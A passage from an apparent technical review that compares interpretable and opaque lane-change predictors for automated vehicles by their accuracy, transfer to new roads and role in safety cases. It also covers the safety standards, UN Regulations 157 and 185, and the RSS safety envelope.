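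The mixture and the trees, by contrast, are only 3.5 points apart in balanced accuracy, but if lane changes made up 5% of cases, 60% of the mixture's alarms would be correct, compared with 74% for the trees. A readable model that performs slightly worse on a balanced benchmark could therefore perform much worse on the road.

However, the evidence for this gap is weak. The false-alarm rates of 3.1% and 1.7% represent about 15 and 8 errors in roughly 480 lane-keeping moments, so a few more or fewer errors would change the result considerably. Comparing models on false alarms requires many more lane-keeping examples than a balanced test set contains.

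### Tests on unfamiliar roads

A model may also lose its advantage on a road that it wasn't trained on. Westny and colleagues used a recurrent network to condense four seconds of traffic and a support vector machine to classify the result. A model trained and tested on both NGSIM motorways was 81.9% accurate. Accuracy was 11.1 points lower when Interstate 80 was used only for testing and 7.5 points lower when Highway 101 was. These differences only approximate the effect of an unfamiliar road, because the test sets differ and the model trained on both roads had more training data.

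The problem is worse than accuracy suggests. On Interstate 80, the model trained on Highway 101 recognised only 34.3% of lane-keeping moments and raised false alarms in the rest. If 5% of moments preceded a lane change, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The model trained on Interstate 80 raised false alarms in 21% of lane-keeping moments on Highway 101, and about 15% of its alarms would be correct at the same rate of lane changes.

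Training several models on different samples of lane keeping and averaging their outputs helped. With five models and the extra inputs for vehicle type and neighbouring lanes, accuracy on Interstate 80 rose to 76.5%, but the combined model still raised a false alarm in 39% of lane-keeping moments.

The effect was smaller in the test between Germany and Hong Kong, where a transformer scored about 3.5 points lower when trained on the other country's data. Neither study tested an interpretable model this way, so they can't show which kind of model's performance drops more.

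A model with interpretable parts may still transfer poorly to new situations. The Alcalá group's twelve-input knowledge-graph predictor, for example, did badly on simulated near-crashes after training only on highD. Peng and colleagues tested LC-LLM on 240 artificial scenes in which a neighbouring vehicle braked hard or accelerated during the lane change. They describe its predictions as accurate but give examples instead of scores, so a comparison isn't possible there either.

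A readable model makes some failures easier to foresee. The model of Westny and colleagues apparently learned a misleading rule about missing lanes on Interstate 80. If a small decision tree had learned the same rule, an engineer could have found it by reading the tree, before testing it on the second road.

### Real price or benchmark artefact

A consistent pattern supports the view that the trade-off is real. Manzour and colleagues describe gap-acceptance rules as interpretable but limited by their hand-set conditions, and the test results fit that description. MOBIL missed more than half of the lane changes in highD, the speed threshold was the weakest method from 3 s onwards, and the Gaussian mixture performed much worse than the trees at 5 and 6 s. A plausible reason is that no single cue is decisive far from the crossing, so a model has to combine many weak ones, which makes it harder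 to read.

The opposing view is that most of the accuracy gap comes from how the models are benchmarked. When prediction time starts, how the data are split and how carefully the models are tuned can each shift a score by several points, as much as the difference between many of the models. Opaque models also benefit most when the test data resemble the training data. On the same data, the differences are often small. Removing the recurrent network from the physics-informed model, which left only trees with named inputs, lowered its score by about half a point on highD. The motif classifier performed about as well as common opaque methods.

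The second view is more convincing for horizons of up to about three seconds on straight motorways. Many cars are already drifting by then, so even a simple model has a strong cue. At 3 s, the mixture was two points behind the trees and level with the transformer. Differences in test method could easily hide or create a gap of that size.

At five or six seconds, the first view is stronger. The mixture's loss of roughly 9 to 12 points is too large to dismiss as noise, although a better interpretable model might recover part of it. The loss also seems larger near ramps, where the physics-informed model lost 3.3 points at a 3 s horizon when its recurrent network was removed.

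MOBIL's performance is weak evidence for a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, since logistic regression is equally readable and did better. Learning from data recovers much of the accuracy lost by using a fixed formula, and the learned model can still be small enough to read.

Researchers could test whether interpretability lowers accuracy with a fairly simple experiment. They would train a small decision tree, a logistic regression, boosted trees and a transformer on the same inputs at a 5 s horizon, split the training and test data by whole recordings, and test all four models on natural traffic from a second country. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't support a claim that interpretability lowers accuracy by ten points, or that it doesn't lower it at all.

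## What interpretability contributes to safety assurance

A good prediction makes an automated vehicle safer only if the vehicle responds well to it. The manufacturer also has to show that the vehicle stays safe when the prediction is wrong. An interpretable model helps mainly with finding, explaining and correcting faults, but it doesn't replace testing. Neither the main vehicle safety standards nor the new UN rules require the model to be interpretable.

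### Tests in which the vehicle acts on the prediction

In their 2026 CARLA experiment, Manzour and colleagues let the ego vehicle act on the predictions of their knowledge-graph model. This gave the vehicle about 2.5 s more to respond, which was enough to avoid a collision.

The ego vehicle treats the target vehicle as if it were already in the lane the model predicts it will enter. It then scores each lane's risk by summing 1 ÷ TTC (time to collision) over the vehicles in that lane, and chooses the lane with the lowest score. A vehicle with a TTC of 4 s adds 0.25 to its lane's score, while two vehicles at 10 s and 20 s add 0.15 between them. The score counts only vehicles whose gap to the ego vehicle is shrinking, so a car alongside at the same speed adds nothing, and a separate check must confirm that the lane is free.

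The model predicted the lane change about 2.5 s before the target crossed the marking. The baseline vehicle did not respond to the target until it entered the lane, so all 2.5 s counted as a gain. A simple detector of sideways movement would have provided some of that warning. The variance-based classifier that Woo and colleagues rebuilt gave an average warning of 1.33 s on NGSIM, and the gain over a baseline like that would have been about 1.2 s. Manzour and colleagues did not test a trajectory-only predictor, so their results don't show that context produced the gain.

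Early braking also did little for comfort. On a measure that weights vibration by how strongly people feel it, the ride scored 1.52 m/s² without prediction and 1.42 m/s² with early braking, both in the range from "uncomfortable" to "very uncomfortable". Moving into a free third lane lowered the score to 0.53 m/s², but the other two vehicles were on a two-lane road and couldn't do this. Each figure comes from a single run. The test also has no scene where the target stays in its lane, so the effect of a false alarm is unknown.

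The Alcalá group had already tried the predictor on real hardware. In *Real-World Deployment of a Lane Change Prediction Architecture*, Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) used a golf cart as the target and a small-scale vehicle as the ego vehicle. The golf cart followed another vehicle in the right lane while the ego vehicle drove in the left lane. When the leading vehicle braked, the golf cart had to brake or move into the ego vehicle's lane.

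With prediction, the ego vehicle began to brake about four seconds before the golf cart crossed the marking, and the golf cart merged without slowing sharply. Without prediction, the ego vehicle kept its speed and the golf cart had to brake hard. Manzour and colleagues describe one scenario of each kind and do not report how many times each was repeated.

The setup avoided most of the difficulties of a real road. A camera on the golf cart measured the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the cart sent its TTC and time headway to the ego vehicle wirelessly. The ego vehicle therefore didn't have to detect anything hidden in front of the target. The other ten inputs had fixed values, including a free left lane and a target driving straight ahead.

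The ego vehicle's small onboard computer looked up each prediction in a table the team had calculated in advance for every combination of input categories. The test had only two live inputs with three categories each, so it could use just nine of the roughly 886,000 combinations that the twelve inputs allow. In effect, the vehicle followed a nine-row rule about time to collision (TTC) and headway. The system made about 15 predictions a second, which shows that this kind of predictor can work on cheap hardware. The ego vehicle responded by stopping, which would be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway.

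### What a safety case has to show

A few successful runs can't establish that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. For that, the manufacturer writes a safety case, which the law firm summary Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) breaks down into claims, arguments and evidence. For a lane-change predictor, the claims would include the following:

- The measurements of the target and its neighbours are accurate enough, even when a truck hides part of the scene.
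- The training and test data cover the roads, traffic and weather in which the vehicle will drive.
- Missed, late and false predictions are rare enough there, including in abrupt cut-ins.
- The vehicle stays acceptably safe when a prediction is wrong.
- The manufacturer will notice if performance gets worse after release, and can correct it.

The fourth claim determines how good the predictor has to be. Suppose a vehicle meets one dangerous cut-in every 10,000 km, the predictor misses 10% of them, and emergency braking fails to prevent a collision in 5% of the misses. That makes one collision every 2 million km. But if a truck that hides a car from the predictor also hides it from the emergency braking system, the 5% could be 50%, which would mean a collision every 200,000 km. An assessor therefore needs evidence about how the predictor and emergency braking fail together, which an explanation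 of the predictor alone doesn't provide.

Four standards cover different parts of this argument:

| Standard | Subject | Example for a lane-change predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory fault freezes the output at "keep" |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The model has had too few abrupt cut-ins to learn from |
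| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain no rain or night driving |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | The case assumes that emergency braking will cover missed cut-ins |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether someone could still prevent the harm. A missed cut-in gets a higher rating if nobody in the vehicle is watching the road and able to correct it, and a higher rating requires stricter development and testing. But ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and a predictor can run exactly as designed and still output "keep" for a car about to pull out. ISO 21448 matters more here because it covers hazards that arise without a fault.

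ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. A readable model can help with the search, because an engineer may notice a bad rule before any test vehicle encounters a situation where the rule fails.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI components. UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. None of the four requires an interpretable model, so a manufacturer can use a transformer if other evidence supports the claims.

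International guidance on automated driving follows the same approach. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes a document covering safe design, verification and validation, and post-release activities for vehicles that can drive themselves under set conditions.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, the UN rule for automated lane keeping, sets a measurable requirement for cut-ins. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The regulation applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version had a limit of 60 km/h, according to the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Amendments later raised this to 130 km/h and allowed the system to change lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

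In the original text, the vehicle must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if

TTC > v_rel ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the ego vehicle's speed minus the other car's. The TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the outer edge of the lane marking. This is the reference point before which the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s.

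The formula describes a vehicle that waits 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². Braking away a speed difference of v_rel at that rate uses up v_rel² ÷ 12 metres of the gap, or v_rel ÷ 12 seconds of time to collision (TTC). If the ego vehicle is travelling at 16 m/s and a car at 10 m/s cuts in, the limit is 6 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 0.85 s, or a gap of 5.1 m. The rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash only if the gap is larger than this.

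A vehicle could pass this test without predicting a cut-in before the other car begins to drift, because it only needs to detect the sideways movement and brake hard. Earlier prediction would allow gentler braking and might prevent some crashes in cut-ins that are too close for the rule to cover.

The regulation also sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. The copy on Lexploria gives this as the automated vehicle's speed multiplied by a required time gap. At 60 km/h the time gap is 1.6 s, which gives a distance of 26.7 m. After a cut-in, the automated vehicle may temporarily be closer than this, and it must restore the distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

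The regulation also sets a requirement through the two model drivers that Olleja and colleagues tested. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the vehicle should avoid an accident in any scenario that these models classify as preventable. All these requirements concern what the vehicle does, so they would apply equally to a rule about lateral speed and a neural network.

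### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for systems that carry out the whole driving task. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Its manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a way to record safety-relevant data, and continuous monitoring after release.

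The rules exist in two forms because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, including the United States, that bring such rules into their own national systems. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements and notes that each country may adopt all or part of the text.

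Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

The new rules contain few fixed limits like the cut-in formula in Regulation 157. They depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They also don't prescribe a type of model, and Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle safety researcher, calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

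Explanations matter mainly after something has gone wrong. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from the engineering association SAE that would require manufacturers to find and explain the root cause of collisions during their real-world or confirmatory tests. If the driving system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes.

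This could be hard with an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed to limited insight into such a system's decisions, difficulty in reproducing them and problems for accident investigators. Governments and companies then gave Japan their views. According to a later summary on GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that explainability matters for finding root causes, but also that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and shouldn't treat them as a special case.

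Requirements for explanations could still change. Japan has proposed discussing amendments or new guidance, and final drafts of the next round of changes are due by January 2029, according to the timetable on GlobalAutoRegs. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through controls on how the manufacturer's organisation handles data, testing and model updates, instead of setting technical requirements for the model. Under that approach, a manufacturer could keep using an opaque predictor as long as it met those controls.

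### One missed cut-in, two predictors

A hypothetical case shows what a readable model would add to such an investigation. A car is travelling at 25 m/s in the right lane, 11 m behind a truck travelling at 22 m/s. The ego vehicle is in the left lane, 39 m behind the car, travelling at 35 m/s. Its planner slows down if the predicted probability that the car will move left exceeds 10%. The predictor gives 1.5%, so the planner does not slow down. The car then pulls out, and the ego vehicle brakes too late.

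Suppose the predictor is a table of counted frequencies combined by Bayes' rule, with no embedding vectors. The TTC is 3.7 s to the truck and 3.9 s between the ego vehicle and the car, so both count as high risk. The calculation compares "left" with "keep":

| Evidence | Effect on the odds of "left" |
|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.05 |
| High risk ahead | × 6 |
| High risk from left follower | × 0.1 |
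| Moving straight | × 0.5 |
| Result | 0.015, or a probability of 1.5% |

An engineer can see at once that the left follower changed the outcome. Without that factor, the probability would have been 13% and the ego vehicle would have slowed down. The engineer can then check the factor of 0.1 against the training data. Most drivers don't pull out in front of a fast car, so a high-risk left follower should be less common in left changes than in lane keeping. If one was present in 0.5% of left changes and 5% of lane-keeping moments, the factor is correct on average.

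The error comes from treating the two risks as independent. A driver about to hit a truck may pull out regardless of who is behind. Raising the factor to 0.8 would bring this prediction to 10.7%, but would also raise the probability for every other car with a fast vehicle behind it on the left. A better correction would add a separate entry for high risk both ahead and behind, based on recordings of near-crashes. Only scenes with both risks would then change, and the engineer could list those scenes before any test drive.

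The Alcalá predictor, which the group trained partly on simulated near-crashes, already behaves more like the corrected table. When Manzour and colleagues studied its inputs for the hardware test, they found that high risk ahead made it predict a left change even if risk in the left lane was also high.

If a neural network made the same error, the engineer could replay the scene with the ego vehicle farther back and might find that the output rises from 1.5% to 13%. That would be good evidence about this scene. To find out where else the problem occurs, the engineer could try ten values for each of the two gaps and two closing speeds, which takes 10,000 runs. A computer can do this quickly, but the results hold only for the values at which the other inputs were fixed.

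Engineers usually correct the error by adding near-crashes to the training data and retraining the network. This may work, but retraining can change any of the weights and therefore the predictions in unrelated scenes. The engineers then have to repeat the full set of tests to find out whether anything got worse.

An assessor who examined the readable table before approval could have questioned the factor of 0.1 and requested a test with a fast car behind the target. After the correction, the assessor could confirm that the change affects only the intended scenes. With the network, the assessor would have to rely on test results and the manufacturer's process for choosing tests. Shapley values for a few scenes might suggest further tests, but wouldn't show that the problem was gone.

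An accident investigator only has to explain this crash. If the vehicle stored the inputs and the version of the model, the investigator could recalculate the 1.5% by hand and show that the predictor had correct measurements but combined them badly. With the network, the investigator could rerun the stored version and confirm its output. Changing the inputs would show which ones affected the output, but not every step that led to it.

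Both investigations depend on what the vehicle recorded. If it stored only its speed, steering and braking, investigators couldn't check either model. Even a complete record wouldn't show what the other driver was thinking.

### The case for readable models and the replies

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because one that did could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user can't easily tell which. Rudin also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, so people should try to build one before accepting an opaque model.

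Gaps and closing speeds are this kind of input, and the small loss of accuracy at horizons of up to about three seconds supports Rudin's argument. The argument is less persuasive at five or six seconds, where the loss may be larger.

Rudin's main examples are also quite different from driving. A defendant or a patient can challenge a decision if someone can explain it, but nobody can review a lane-change prediction before the vehicle acts on it. The benefit of interpretability therefore has to come from better design beforehand or better investigation afterwards.

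Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for individual decisions, and they recommend validating the model thoroughly instead. By the same reasoning, a well-tested opaque predictor could be a better choice for driving than an interpretable one that misses more cut-ins.

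There is also evidence that readability can give people false confidence. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. Engineers with time and recorded data should do better than participants in an online experiment, but the result is a good reason to test whether a readable predictor helps them find errors.

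Dangerous cut-ins are rare, which limits what testing can show. Monitoring after release can add evidence from many more kilometres without waiting for crashes. The European Commission has proposed safety indicators that include near misses. In a test summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision (TTC) distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A randomly chosen crash therefore had a more dangerous TTC than a randomly chosen moment of normal driving about 83% of the time.

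A manufacturer could track the share of cut-ins for which a lane-change predictor gave less than one second of warning. A rising share would reveal a problem whether the model was readable or opaque. The cause would be easier to find in a readable model, so monitoring and interpretability work well together.

### A safety envelope around the predictor

Another way to limit the damage from bad predictions is to restrict what the ego vehicle may do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye, presents a set of such restrictions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS uses assumptions about how hard other vehicles might brake or swerve, instead of predicting what they will do.

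For a vehicle following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = vρ + aρ² ÷ 2 + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_l² ÷ 2b_max

where:

- v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_l its leader's speed.
- ρ is the ego vehicle's response time.
- a is the hardest the ego vehicle might accelerate before it responds.
- b_min is the braking that the ego vehicle will then apply at least.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the leader.

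The first three terms add up to the ego vehicle's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The ego vehicle must then respond within ρ, for example by braking at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again.

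How cautious the ego vehicle must be depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose it is travelling at 36 m/s behind a car at 33 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the safe distance is 121 m, a headway of 3.4 s. If b_min is 6 m/s², it is 64 m, or 1.8 s. The larger distance would take up a lot of road and encourage other drivers to move into the gap, each of whom would make the ego vehicle slow down again. The smaller distance is enough only if the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

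RSS is also much stricter than the cut-in rule in Regulation 157. In the earlier case of a vehicle at 16 m/s and a car at 10 m/s, the regulation's limit is 5.1 m, while RSS gives 26 m with b_min at 6 m/s². The regulation assumes the other car keeps its speed, whereas RSS allows for it braking hard.

RSS guarantees that there will be no collisions only if every driver follows the rules and its assumptions hold. A driver who cuts in can remove the safe distance before the ego vehicle has time to respond. RSS then holds that driver responsible and requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another, but it can't ensure that this is possible.

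Prediction is most useful in this situation. Suppose a car at 33 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 36 m/s, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s² because of stopped traffic. The car stops about 88 m beyond the ego vehicle's position at the time of the cut-in. Even if the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after half a second, it needs 99 m to stop, so it hits the car.

If a predictor had warned the ego vehicle 2.5 s earlier and the vehicle had braked gently at 2 m/s², its speed at the cut-in would have been 31 m/s and the gap about 26 m. It would then have stopped nearly 19 m short of the car. The envelope limits the harm a wrong prediction can do in ordinary traffic, but a good prediction can still prevent crashes that the envelope can't.

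The envelope is itself a readable model, so an assessor can check the formula, the assumptions and every braking command that follows from them. Supporters of RSS therefore also rely on interpretability, but they apply it to the ego vehicle's actions rather than to predictions about other drivers.

### Errors that an explanation can't rule out

An explanation can show why a model gave a particular output, but estimating the model's error rate requires counting its errors. If a predictor catches all of n independent cut-ins, its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. A perfect result on all 50 CRASH scenes would therefore show only that the miss rate in scenes of that kind was below about 6%. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take a perfect result on about 3,000 cut-ins. The same calculation applies to a five-branch decision tree and a transformer.

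Readable rules also produce predictions in situations they weren't designed for. At roadworks, a driver may follow temporary lines across the old lane marking. The model could predict a left lane change because the car is moving left relative to that marking. The explanation would be clear and would match the calculation, but the prediction would be wrong because the car is staying in its temporary lane. An engineer who thought of roadworks could find this problem by reading the rule, but reading it wouldn't reveal every situation that nobody has thought of.

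Every explanation of a prediction starts from the measurements the predictor receives. If an interpretable model missed a lane change because a truck was hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, an investigator could check each step of its calculation and find no mistake. Only an independent measurement, such as footage from a roadside camera or another driver's dashcam, would reveal the truck.
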